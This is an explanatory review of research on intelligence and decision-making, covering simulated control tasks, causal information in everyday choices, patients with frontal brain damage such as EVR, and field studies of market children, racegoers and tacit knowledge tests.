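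Süß and Kretzschmar also report a study of 152 university students who managed a simulated forestry company. The program used invented names for trees and pests, and general knowledge of forestry did not significantly predict success. Reasoning correlated 0.34 with success and working memory 0.32. Neither significantly improved the prediction when added to the other, so the researchers could not separate the contributions of these two closely related abilities.

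These modest correlations are compatible with Dörner's idea of a general ability to run things that intelligence tests miss. If it exists, people who manage one simulation well should manage others well too. In another study that Süß and Kretzschmar discuss, university students ran a shirt factory, a power station and a high-technology company. Their results correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 between simulations, although the results for each simulation were considerably more reliable than that. Intelligence test scores accounted for almost all of the overlap. Much of the skill that intelligence did not explain was therefore specific to one simulation, which counts against a separate general ability.

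### MicroDYN, a test made of small systems

Other researchers used much smaller systems to try to solve the reliability problem. *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* describes MicroDYN, a test by Samuel Greiff, Joachim Funke and colleagues in which participants spend about five minutes on each of several systems. A system usually has up to three inputs that the participant can change and up to three outputs that respond. In one system, the inputs are kinds of training for a handball team and the outputs include the power of the players' throws.

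The following example has invented numbers and only two kinds of training, A and B. Throwing power and motivation both start at 10. Each hour of A raises power by 2 and motivation by 1, and each hour of B lowers motivation by 1. The participant doesn't know any of this and has to do three things:

1. Explore the inputs. One hour of A alone raises power to 12 and motivation to 11. One hour of B alone lowers only motivation. Someone who tries an hour of each together will see motivation stay the same, and may wrongly conclude that neither affects it. A round without any training shows whether the outputs change by themselves.
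2. Draw the causal diagram. The participant draws arrows from A to power and motivation, and another from B to motivation.
3. Steer the system to a target, say power of 18 and motivation of 12. Power needs four hours of A, which also raise motivation to 14, and two hours of B then bring motivation down to 12.

The best way to explore is to vary one thing at a time. The café owner could not do this because she had no control over the weather, so she needed a coin flip to separate its effect from the awning's. A MicroDYN participant controls every input, so researchers know exactly what a good experimenter would do and can score how well participants find the causes separately from how well they use them.

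MicroDYN, however, leaves out most of what made Lohhausen hard. *When Less Is Less* asks how likely a business consultant would be to restructure a company by varying one thing at a time. Funke, who helped to develop MicroDYN, warned that such small systems "run the danger of becoming minimal valid systems".

### How closely control tasks follow intelligence

*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 47 studies with 13,740 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and success in controlling simulated systems was 0.43, so the two shared 19% of their variance. Süß and Kretzschmar give the 95% confidence interval as 0.37 to 0.49. The average correlation was 0.47 for measures of reasoning alone, but there was no significant difference between kinds of intelligence measure. The advantage of reasoning over an overall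 intelligence score in the shirt factory simulation may therefore not be typical.

The type of simulation mattered more. The correlation was 0.58 for small systems such as MicroDYN and 0.34 for realistic ones such as the shirt factory. Small systems give more reliable scores, which raises the correlation. They also make prior knowledge nearly irrelevant, so participants rely mostly on reasoning. Control tasks that more closely resemble a real job also depend more on what people already know about that job.

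Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020), in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, report that the correlation for small systems rises to 0.72 after correction for unreliability. Stadler and colleagues took a correlation below 1 as evidence that the two abilities are distinct. Hambrick and colleagues are less convinced. They would prefer to compare a general factor from many kinds of intelligence test with one from many kinds of control task, and they expect the two factors to correlate very highly.

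Researchers have therefore asked whether control tasks predict anything that intelligence tests don't. Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke reported in 2012 that adding MicroDYN scores to reasoning scores slightly improved the prediction of school grades. *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?* puts the usual gain in such studies at 5% of the variance in grades. Süß and Kretzschmar object that these studies often measure reasoning with a single test, such as Raven's matrices. MicroDYN could then improve the prediction simply because it measures parts of intelligence that Raven's leaves out.

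A 2016 study by Kretzschmar, Wüstenberg, Greiff and a colleague lets us check this explanation. They gave 227 German university students a broad intelligence test and two control tests, MicroDYN and a similar one. Adding the control tests improved predictions of grades based on reasoning with figures, but not predictions based on the general factor from the whole intelligence test. In a separate study of 560 high school students in Luxembourg, also described by Hambrick and colleagues, scores on control tasks correlated 0.39 on average with school achievement. The correlation fell to 0.15 once the researchers removed what the tasks shared with several tests of reasoning. Most of MicroDYN's apparent advantage thus seems to come from measuring intelligence too narrowly, although a small part may be real. The dispute continued in 2017 with *Sometimes More is Too Much*, in which Greiff, Stadler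 and colleagues replied to critics of the small-system approach.

School grades are also an odd standard for a test of practical problem-solving, because they depend largely on exams. One study that Süß and Kretzschmar cite used a better standard, the job performance of police officers over 20 months. Intelligence, success in two simulations and knowledge acquired from the simulations together explained 24.9% of the variance in performance. Of that, 7.3 percentage points were unique to intelligence, 3.9 to success in the simulations and 3.0 to the acquired knowledge. Simulations may therefore add a little to intelligence tests when predicting job performance. However, the study used short intelligence scales, and a fuller test might have explained some of the variance attributed to the simulations.

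Experts who rate the demands of jobs also see a close connection. Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (*Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, 2017) found a correlation of 0.86 across 691 occupations between the rated importance of complex problem-solving and that of fluid ability. Because this correlation is across occupations, not people, jobs that need one ability may nearly always need the other even if many people are much better at one than the other.

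### Causal information about familiar decisions

In a control task, people who learn the correct causes can use them to reach the target. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether correct causal information also helps with everyday choices. In the first experiment, 1,718 American adults advised Jane, a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight but also have fun and do her homework. The options were to take a 30-minute walk every weekend, maintain a healthy diet, avoid hanging out with friends or watch less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct. A third of the participants saw only the question, a third also read a text about what affects body weight, and a third saw the same information as a diagram with arrows.

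The information made the answers worse. Without it, 88.8% correctly chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those who read the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram. Many of the others chose the weekend walk, perhaps because the information reminded them that exercise also affects weight but didn't make clear that one short walk a week does little. The share of correct answers was also so high without the information that it could fall further than it could rise.

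The second experiment used a less familiar subject. Participants advised Bob, who has type 2 diabetes, about an evening at a fast food restaurant. The best answer was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, which combines diet with exercise. Among people without diabetes, a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among people with diabetes, 8 of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and 5 of 10 with it, but these groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

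Zheng and colleagues repeated both questions with new participants and asked how confident they were. The diagram about weight again lowered accuracy, from 89.1% to 77.4%, and the share who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5%. Among people without diabetes who answered the question about Bob, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 86.6%, and the share who felt very confident rose from 41.7% to 68.8%. The effects are therefore unlikely to be chance results from one sample. The researchers suggest that people struggle to combine new causal information with what they already believe.

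A fourth experiment, with 586 participants, showed that people could use causal information about something unfamiliar. In one question, a factory owner wanted his conveyor belt to run as fast as possible, and participants used a text or diagram to work out which switches to turn on. About nine in ten got it right. Across three such invented systems, 81.0% of answers were correct with a diagram, compared with 65.2% for questions about retirement savings and diabetes. On the savings question alone, causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%.

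The fall in accuracy is more certain than the explanation that prior beliefs caused it. Information made answers about savings worse whether or not people had managed a retirement plan. In the fourth experiment, the diabetes information did not significantly improve the answers of people without diabetes. The real and invented questions also differed in wording and difficulty, not only in familiarity. Zheng and colleagues did rule out one alternative, that experienced people ignored the diagrams, because experienced people spent as long on the questions as inexperienced people did.

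None of these experiments measured intelligence, but the fourth hints at a link between abstract and everyday causal reasoning. People who did better on the invented systems also did better on the diabetes question. The same tendency was weaker for the savings question and could be due to chance. Being able to reason about switches and conveyor belts may therefore help with everyday decisions, but people who can do so may still fail to apply what they have just read to a subject they think they know.

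In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to explain their answers to similar questions. Accuracy was again highest without causal information, at 61.6%, compared with 53.5% with text and 50.1% with diagrams. People given a diagram did better if they said they had relied only on it. Those given text did worse if they said it partly matched their beliefs. This fits the idea that people have difficulty combining new information with what they already believe, though their accounts of their own reasoning may be inaccurate.

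The explanations also show that some participants had reasons for their "wrong" answers. In one question, Robert is at risk of diabetes and has high blood pressure. The researchers counted medication for his blood pressure as the correct advice, and walking instead of driving twice a month as wrong, because high blood pressure puts him at risk. But that alone does not show that lowering it would reduce the risk, just as the café's sales figures did not show that the awning increased drink sales. One participant chose exercise because they thought people took too much medication. That may be poor medical advice, but it reflects a preference about treatment as well as a belief about causes.

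## Patients with high IQ and ruinous decisions after brain injury

In healthy people, higher intelligence scores usually go with at least slightly better results on rationality tests and simulated systems. After some brain injuries, people keep their high scores but make ruinous decisions. Many of these patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, just above and behind the eyes.

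### An accountant who lost his judgement

In *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985), Eslinger and Damásio described a patient known as EVR. He was a successful accountant until a tumour began to press on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it when he was 35, and the operation left both lobes damaged.

*Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes EVR's life afterwards. He went back to work after three months, but soon quit to invest in a building partnership with a former coworker who had lost his own job. He lost all his savings. Several later employers fired him, usually because he was late and disorganised. His wife of many years left him, a second marriage also ended in divorce, and he moved in with his parents. Before buying anything small, he compared brands, prices and ways to buy it in great detail.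 He refused to part with dead houseplants, six broken fans and five broken television sets.

Two years after surgery, his verbal IQ was 120 and his performance IQ, which depends less on language, was 108. About 91% of people score below 120 and 70% below 108. He also did very well on a card-sorting test that doctors use to detect frontal lobe damage.

EVR's good scores misled people. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional and that psychotherapy could help. Eslinger and Damásio report that others considered him a malingerer, because he could not meet his responsibilities despite his superior measured intelligence. By then, the changes in his behaviour had lasted eight years.

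EVR could still reason about other people's problems. In one test question, a psychiatrist refuses to treat a man after learning that the man once had to eat human flesh to survive. EVR answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge whether he deserved treatment. Loring and Meador consider this contrast between good answers and bad choices the most valuable part of the case. It resembles an extreme form of the gap between what people can do and what they are inclined to do.

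### Errands and card games

Because the usual tests missed the problem, researchers tried to build tests more like ordinary life. In the Multiple Errands Test, people go to a real shopping street with a list of simple jobs, such as buying a brown loaf and finding the information they need to send a postcard. They must also follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible. None of the errands is difficult, but participants have to decide for themselves what to do first and when to move on.

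In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) gave three patients two open-ended tests of this kind. All three had severe difficulties and typically spent too long on individual tasks, although they scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception. Shallice and Burgess ruled out memory and motivation as explanations and argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it. Someone with this problem might plan to buy bread after posting a letter and then remember only if she passed a bakery.

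*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes LG, a patient with ventromedial damage whose behaviour may come from a similar failure. A researcher told him to walk from the centre of his home town to his workplace. He started on the right route, then turned off towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he got there, he could say where he should have been. Frequent reminders of his goal kept him on course.

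Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) used a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turn over cards from any of four decks. Every card pays out, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though the players don't know this in advance.

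| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties | Total penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare but larger | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare but larger | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D, but on average players lose $25 per card from A and B and gain $25 per card from C and D. At that rate, someone who took all 100 cards from deck A would lose $2,500, more than the loan.

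The 44 healthy players tried every deck and at first often went back to A and B, but eventually they took most of their cards from C and D. EVR and six patients with similar damage started the same way but kept returning to A and B. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played about as well as healthy people, even though several had poor memories. EVR took the test four times over about seven months and never improved, whereas healthy people did.

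Bechara and colleagues asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even they could not calculate the net result of each deck. So players have to rely on a rough estimate, as people do when they choose a business partner. In other respects, the game is still a test, because players know that their goal is to make money and they see the result of each choice at once.

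The researchers chose these patients partly because their records already showed abnormal decision-making, so the results can't show how common the problem is among people with this kind of damage. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) cites better evidence, a study of 344 people that compared the location of brain damage with test performance. Poor results on the gambling task were most strongly associated with ventromedial damage, and poor results on tests of executive function (the control of attention and behaviour) with damage to other frontal areas. However, several smaller studies found that damage to the outer part of the frontal lobes also made people worse at the gambling task.

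### Why the patients decide badly

Patients might choose decks A and B because they are too fond of rewards or because penalties don't bother them. To test these explanations, Bechara and colleagues made a version of the game with immediate penalties and delayed rewards. The patients now seemed to be influenced more by the penalties than by the rewards, so neither explanation fits both results. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients neglect future consequences, whether good or bad, which describes their failure well but doesn't explain it.

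Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that when people think about a possible outcome, their bodies partly repeat the emotional reaction they have had to similar outcomes. For example, someone considering a risky loan may feel slightly uneasy and turn it down before doing any sums. Someone without the ventromedial area could still list the loan's consequences but would not feel that any of them were bad.

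The main evidence comes from measurements of sweating. Healthy players start to sweat slightly before they take a card from a bad deck, but patients don't. Patients also sweat less in response to emotional pictures and music. But the missing reaction to the decks could be a result of poor learning rather than its cause, since a player who hasn't learned that deck A is dangerous has no reason to feel uneasy about it. Schneider and Koenigs add that patients show more anger and irritability than healthy people and do badly on some memory tasks that involve neither emotion nor choice.

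A second explanation is that the damage disrupts people's sense of how much things are worth to them. Patients are less consistent in simple preferences between foods, colours or famous people, and their preferences sometimes run in a circle, as in the earlier example of tea, coffee and water. In one study, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. They also have trouble changing their choices when a good option turns bad. This could explain part of their failure at the gambling task, because decks A and B look best at first. However, another study found that patients' choices were consistent with the values they gave the options.

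A third explanation is that patients can't imagine the future well. When researchers ask them to describe events that might happen to them, they describe events closer to the present than healthy people do. It is less clear whether they are also more impatient. One study found that delay reduced the value of a reward more for patients than for others, but an earlier study by Fellows and Farah found no such effect.

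*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) measured how far ahead patients plan. Ten patients with ventromedial damage, eight with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people each played 40 rounds of a board game against a computer. Players took turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a row won. The researchers fitted a model to each person's moves to estimate how many moves ahead they looked and how often they overlooked something important, such as three pieces already in a row. Patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both other groups, looked less far ahead and overlooked important things more often.

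Holton and colleagues also used a simpler task, a short series of two-way choices, and found no differences between the groups. But they found little sign of planning in anyone, including healthy people, so this result does not show that patients can plan well when a task is easy.

The last explanation is that patients think of too few options. In one study, researchers asked people what they could do about an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay, and patients with ventromedial damage came up with fewer workable answers. In another, these patients took longer than healthy people to look for apartments but found fewer suitable ones. This explanation doesn't fit EVR well. He handled hypothetical social problems about as well as healthy people, and his long comparisons of brands and prices suggest that he had plenty of options but couldn't settle on one. Trouble deciding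 how much each difference mattered would explain this better. Patients probably don't all fail for the same reason, and one person may have several of these problems at once.

### A patient who bet better than healthy people

Similar damage can also improve some decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes MJ, a 59-year-old man with damage to both sides of this region. He had fallen onto railings during an assault 29 years earlier and spent two weeks in a coma. He later returned to a demanding job and kept it. He scored 95 on a verbal comprehension index and 117 on a perceptual reasoning index, and performed normally on the Iowa Gambling Task.

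MJ played a 160-round betting game. In each round he chose red or blue, then decided how much money to bet on it. Each colour had a 70% or 30% chance of winning, which changed from time to time without warning. The two colours changed independently, so both could be good or bad at once. A player should therefore bet according to how likely the chosen colour is to win, even if the other colour is just as good. At 70%, each pound bet gains 40 pence on average, and at 30% it loses 40 pence.

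MJ won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy people, who won about £14 on average. He didn't win significantly more often, but he won more money because he bet high when his chosen colour was likely to win. Healthy people tended to repeat the size of their previous bet even when the odds had changed, and MJ did this less. Sixteen patients with damage on one side of the brain also did this less, but they won only about £8 on average.

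Luck may have contributed to MJ's result, since it comes from one man in one game and healthy people's winnings varied widely. His better betting also did not extend to everyday decisions. He sometimes took more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, hugged people he didn't know and lost his temper for very little reason. Manohar and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial area brings recent experience and context into decisions. That would hurt in a game where the last bet is irrelevant, but it could help in daily life, where recent events are often informative.

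### From injured brains to healthy ones

EVR had high test intelligence and still lost his savings, a dissociation that shows such intelligence is not sufficient for good decisions. His case is weaker evidence that tests cannot measure the ability he lost. The board game has fixed rules and a clear goal, as an IQ test does, and patients with ventromedial damage still did worse at it, so a broader set of tests than the usual ones might detect at least some of the problem.

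These cases also don't show how much healthy people differ in judgement, or why. A pianist who breaks a wrist can no longer play well, but uninjured pianists don't necessarily differ in skill because of their wrists. Similarly, the ventromedial area could be necessary for good decisions but work about equally well in nearly everyone without an injury. The correlation between intelligence and decision-making among healthy people could then be high or low.

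Published cases may also exaggerate how often brain injury damages judgement but spares intelligence. Doctors have less reason to write about patients who lose both or neither, because those patients are less puzzling than EVR. Loring and Meador describe K.M., who had surgery for epilepsy that removed about a third of both frontal lobes. His IQ rose from 83 to 94, though he took a different form of the test the second time. He became considerate and popular, served in the army and managed his money without much difficulty. The removed tissue was already diseased and may have been disturbing the rest of his brain.

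Doctors' expectations can affect their reports too. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848 and became the most famous patient with frontal damage. For twenty years, most American medical journals that mentioned him relied on a doctor who had declared him fully recovered. In 1868, another doctor, who had treated Gage after the accident, published the first detailed account of how obstinate and erratic he had become.

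Group studies avoid some of these problems, but the groups are small and mixed. *Contextual Modulation of Semantic Coherence in vmPFC Patients' Mental Constructions* (2026) included only eight patients with ventromedial damage, three of whom had impaired long-term memory. The cause of the damage also matters, because a slow-growing tumour gives the brain time to adapt, while a blow to the head often causes damage far from the visible injury.

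EVR, MJ and the errand patients all grew up with healthy brains. Injuries in infancy tell us more about whether a person could acquire test intelligence without ordinary judgement. Loring and Meador describe a woman who was run over by a vehicle at 15 months and a man who had a frontal tumour removed at three months. As adults, neither could keep a job, both stole, and both neglected their children. Unlike EVR, they also gave poor answers to questions about social situations, presumably because they had never learned the rules. Yet Schneider and Koenigs report that people with such early injuries tend to have relatively normal intelligence scores. This is some evidence for the strongest sense of separability, but it comes from a handful of people, and their scores were roughly normal, not high like EVR's.

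## Field studies of practical skill outside the classroom

EVR lost his judgement through an injury but kept his test scores. Healthy people can also be good at one task and bad at another that looks closely related, because they have practised only one of them. Researchers have looked for such people at market stalls, in warehouses and at racetracks. They watch how well people do a familiar task, then give them a school test or an IQ test.

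### Market children and schoolchildren in India

*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and 471 children from nearby schools who had never sold anything in a market. MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work* describes the three main rounds of tests.

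In Kolkata, researchers posed as ordinary shoppers at the stalls of 201 children. A shopper might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. A child could do the sum without paper like this:

1. A kilogram of potatoes costs 20 rupees. The customer wants 200 grams less, which is a fifth of a kilogram and worth 4 rupees, so the potatoes cost 16.
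2. A kilogram of onions costs 15 rupees, so 100 grams cost 1.5 and the extra 400 grams cost 6. The onions cost 21.
3. Together they cost 37 rupees.
4. From 37 to 40 is 3, from 40 to 100 is 60, and from 100 to 200 is 100. The change is 163 rupees.

By the second try, the children got sums like this right 95% to 98% of the time. The researchers then gave them a standard Indian mathematics test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and only 54% got two subtractions of two-digit numbers right. Since nearly all of them had given correct change, roughly four in ten must have succeeded at the stall and then failed the written subtractions.

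This comparison alone could mislead, because a child who sells potatoes all day may know by heart what 800 grams cost. Banerjee and colleagues checked for memorised answers, help from others, high incentives and the lower stress of a familiar format, and none of these explained the results. The children also did well on hypothetical sales and on spoken problems about concrete situations.

A second round, with 400 working children in Delhi, gave similar results. Only about 15% of those who also went to school had average proficiency in mathematics. The researchers then tested the reverse with 200 pupils who did not work in markets, drawn from 17 Delhi schools. With pencil, paper, unlimited time and one chance to correct themselves, 96% could solve typical problems. In a pretend market this fell to 60%, although the pupils still had paper and unlimited time.

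A third round gave more than 200 children from both groups the same kinds of problem under the same conditions.

| Problem | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Market sale, limited time, no paper | 85% | 10% |
| Word problem about a boy buying two vegetables, no aids | About a third | Under 1% |
| Division and subtraction with pencil and paper | 45% | 59% |

Each group did better than the other on the kind of arithmetic it had practised, but the working children were 75 percentage points ahead on the market sale and only 14 behind on the written problems. Many of them had also practised written arithmetic, since they were in school or had been until the age of 12 or 13, whereas the schoolchildren had no practice at selling.

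The two groups also calculated differently. To multiply 43 by 11, the working children seemed to take 43 × 10 and add 43. They did better on problems that allowed a shortcut through round numbers, but the schoolchildren did not. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the schoolchildren used very inefficient written calculations, could not combine different operations and were too slow for a real sale. "They learned an algorithm but didn't understand it," Banerjee told MIT News. Esther Duflo, an economist who worked on the study with him, blames a strict curriculum rather than the teachers.

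Nobody assigned the children to markets or schools at random. Families may send their quickest children to sell, and children who keep giving the wrong change may soon stop selling. This selection could explain part of the difference between the groups, but not why the same child gives the right change and fails at written subtraction.

The group averages don't show whether the more intelligent children in each group were better at both kinds of arithmetic. The researchers tested only the sums, but a child at a stall also has to decide how many onions to buy for the day and which customers can pay later. The study therefore shows that people can have a skill they need for practical decisions without having the school version of it, and vice versa, but it provides less evidence about how good their decisions are.

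### Coconuts, milk crates and written sums

For *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann bought things from five street sellers aged 9 to 15 in Recife, Brazil, then gave each child a formal test with the same sums. The children answered 98% of the sums correctly on the street, 74% when they were presented as word problems and 37% as bare arithmetic.

One 12-year-old sold coconuts for 35 cruzeiros each. When asked the price of four, the child started from 105 for three, added 30 to get 135 and then 5 to get 140. In the formal test, the same child worked out 35 × 4 on paper and wrote 200. The child multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, wrote 0 and carried the 2, but added it to the 3 before multiplying instead of afterwards. Someone thinking about coconuts would notice that four at less than 40 each can't cost 200, but the written method gave the child nothing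 to check the answer against.

The Brazilian researchers tested only five children, too few to show how common this is, and did not test pupils who had never worked as sellers. The Indian study had a large enough sample and included such pupils.

Similar results from adults suggest that unfinished schooling isn't the only cause. The anthropologist Jean Lave describes American dairy workers who made no mistakes assembling orders in a warehouse but averaged 64% on a formal arithmetic test. Shoppers who calculated well in the supermarket averaged under 60% on such a test. These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap, because people outside a test can often avoid a hard sum. A shopper who can't tell which of two jars is cheaper per gram can buy the one she likes. In India the researchers chose the quantities, so the children couldn't avoid hard sums.

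### Predicting the odds at a racetrack

The studies of street arithmetic compared people's work with a school test. Ceci and Liker's *A Day at the Races* (1986) used an IQ test, so it bears more directly on test intelligence. The subjects were 30 men who had spent many years going to harness races, in which each horse pulls a light two-wheeled cart.

The men used printed records of the horses' earlier races to predict the odds at the start of ten races. These odds depend on how much money the public has bet on each horse. Ceci and Liker counted a man as an expert if he named the favourite in at least nine of the ten races and the top three in the right order in at least five. Fourteen men qualified and 16 did not. The average IQ in both groups was about 100.

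Each man then judged a series of invented horses, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to his answers to see how he combined the facts. In the simplest model, every fact is worth a fixed number of points. For example, a horse that had to run outside the others in its last race, and so covered more ground, might always get two extra points. In a model with interactions, the value of one fact depends on the others. Running on the outside might be worth five points in a fast race against strong horses and almost nothing in a slow one.

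The experts' judgements fitted a model in which up to seven facts interacted, while the non-experts' judgements were simpler. The complexity of a man's reasoning was almost unrelated to his IQ (the correlation was −0.07). Experts with low IQs reasoned in a more complex way than non-experts with high IQs.

Detterman and Spry (1988), in *Is It Smart to Play the Horses?*, objected that the sample was small and unusually selected and that the measures were unreliable. In a sample of 30, an observed correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.42 to 0.30. In a sample of 14, the range is about −0.58 to 0.48. Low reliability adds to this uncertainty. The study they criticized therefore can't rule out a modest link like those in other research on practical tasks.

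Selection could also have hidden a link between IQ and skill. All the men had kept up an expensive and demanding hobby for years. If clever men tend to stay with it because they enjoy the statistics, while less clever men stay only if they have a knack for it, then the less clever men who remained would be unusually good. IQ would then seem unimportant even if it had helped everyone at the start.

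Ceci and Liker defended their conclusion in a reply, *Stalking the IQ–Expertise Link* (1988). Their measure of complexity can't have been just noise, because it separated the experts from the non-experts. Although the sample was small, the low-IQ experts show that a man with a below-average IQ can learn to weigh many facts together in a subject he cares about. This is a narrower result than showing that IQ has no effect on skill at the racetrack.

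Researchers have studied far more chess players than racegoers, so chess gives a better idea of how cognitive ability relates to skill. In a meta-analysis, Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two, with 0.32 among players without an official ranking and 0.14 among ranked players. The correlation may be lower among ranked players because practice makes ability less important or because weaker players have quit. A weak link among experienced racegoers would fit this pattern.

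The racetrack experts also predicted the odds, not the winners. The odds depend on how other people bet, so someone can predict them perfectly and still lose money. A bettor profits only by knowing when the others are wrong and betting accordingly. The experts had learned to make complex judgements, but the test did not show that they made good bets.

In a follow-up, *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report that knowledge like the experts' does not transfer to an unfamiliar situation until somebody points out the similarities. So the experts could apply what they had learned to other subjects, but they did not see this for themselves, and in daily life there is usually nobody to tell them.

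### Tests of tacit knowledge

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg drew a bolder conclusion from findings like these. He argues that conventional tests favour people with good memories and analytical ability, and that they label some people with the talents to succeed in life as unintelligent. He divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. RIOT IQ's *Is practical intelligence a real ability separate from general intelligence* summarises his view that practical intelligence helps people understand and adapt to their environment. RIOT IQ, which sells an intelligence test, rejects the idea.

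To measure practical intelligence, Sternberg and Richard Wagner wrote tests of tacit knowledge, the know-how people need for a job but are not openly taught. The US Army funded research on tacit knowledge, including a report by Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg (2002), *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence*.

A typical question describes a situation at work and lists possible responses. For example, a new manager finds that an older colleague ignores her instructions. She could raise it with him in private, complain to their boss, or wait until he needs her help. The test taker rates how good each option is, and the score depends on how closely the ratings match those of people successful in that job. This assumes that successful people know why they succeeded. If their success came partly from luck or family connections, a high score may reflect unfounded beliefs they share rather than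 practical skill.

Wagner and Sternberg reported that tacit knowledge scores had little to do with IQ. In one group of Yale students, the scores correlated only 0.16 with a test of verbal reasoning. Among 45 managers on a leadership course, they correlated 0.61 with performance in a management exercise and hardly at all with IQ. Wagner and Sternberg also found that Yale students' scores on a test about managing a business correlated 0.58 with their scores on one about an academic career. Sternberg and his colleagues took this as a sign that practical intelligence is general and not just knowledge of one job.

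Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, disputed nearly all of this. She argued that the theory looks plausible only if one ignores the evidence against it, and that its defenders had reported their results selectively. The evidence on tacit knowledge came from a few poorly documented studies in five occupations. In her view, no result from such studies could show that a second ability is as general as g. In the same issue of *Intelligence*, Sternberg defended his research programme as a whole and Gottfredson replied. Barrett, Kramen and Lueke (2003) thought that claims for this and other new kinds of intelligence would fail American courts' standards for scientific evidence.

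The correlation of 0.58 is weaker support than it seems. Both tests used the same format, which would raise the correlation, and both were about getting ahead in a professional career. Most undergraduates have held neither job, so their scores can hardly reflect years of experience and probably depend more on general knowledge of how offices and people work.

Range restriction probably lowered these scores' correlations with IQ as well. McDaniel and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the lack of a link among Yale students. If the students' scores were bunched as closely as those in the earlier example of a private university, the correction would raise the correlation from 0.16 to about 0.29. Sternberg and Brody (2003) debated such corrections for another of Sternberg's tests. Brody accepts that the corrections depend on assumptions that may be wrong, but points out that uncorrected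 correlations are distorted too.

Much more data exist on situational judgement tests, which employers use and which ask the same kind of question. McDaniel, Morgeson and colleagues (2001), in *Use of situational judgment tests to predict job performance*, combined 79 correlations between these tests and general cognitive ability, from nearly 17,000 people. The average was 0.46 after statistical corrections, so scores on these tests shared about 21% of their variance with test intelligence. The tests also helped predict job performance, with an estimated correlation of 0.34 based on 10,640 people.

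The wording of the instructions also matters. In a later meta-analysis, McDaniel and colleagues (2007) found that test scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.35 when the test asked which response was best, and at about 0.19 when it asked what people would do. This resembles the difference between what people can do and what they tend to do. Asking people what they would do reveals more of their personality, though job applicants may say what they think the employer wants to hear.

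### What it would take to find a second general ability

Evidence for a general practical ability would have to take the same form as Spearman's evidence for g. People who are good at selling vegetables would also have to be better than others at unrelated practical tasks, such as settling a quarrel or planning a journey, and test intelligence could not fully explain that tendency.

Studies of market sums and racehorses don't test whether practical intelligence is a general ability separate from g, because each looks at one practical skill. Suppose two children have the same general ability, and one goes to work in a market while the other only goes to school. After a few years the first will be better at giving change and the second at written division. Their results would look like those from Delhi even if g were the only general ability, because the children would differ only in what they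 had learned.

If anything, the fact that these skills did not transfer counts against a general practical ability. The working children could not apply their skill to written sums with the same operations, and the racegoers did not recognise that a problem about shares was similar to the one they already knew. The study in which the same students managed three different simulations does test for a general ability, and found little sign of one.

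Sternberg's own group also found that results depended on place. Grigorenko and colleagues, in *Academic and practical intelligence*, tested 261 Yup'ik teenagers in Alaska, most of them from small villages and the rest from a larger town. The town teenagers did better on a vocabulary test, and the village teenagers did better on a test of local know-how, such as hunting and fishing. In the villages, the know-how test was better than the intelligence tests at predicting how adults and other teenagers rated a person's practical skills. This was not true in the town. The researchers accept that conventional tests predict performance "at least to some degree" in many situations, but add that people who apply a mental process well in one context may not apply it well in another. That is a fair objection to relying on IQ tests alone, but it applies equally to a single score of practical intelligence.

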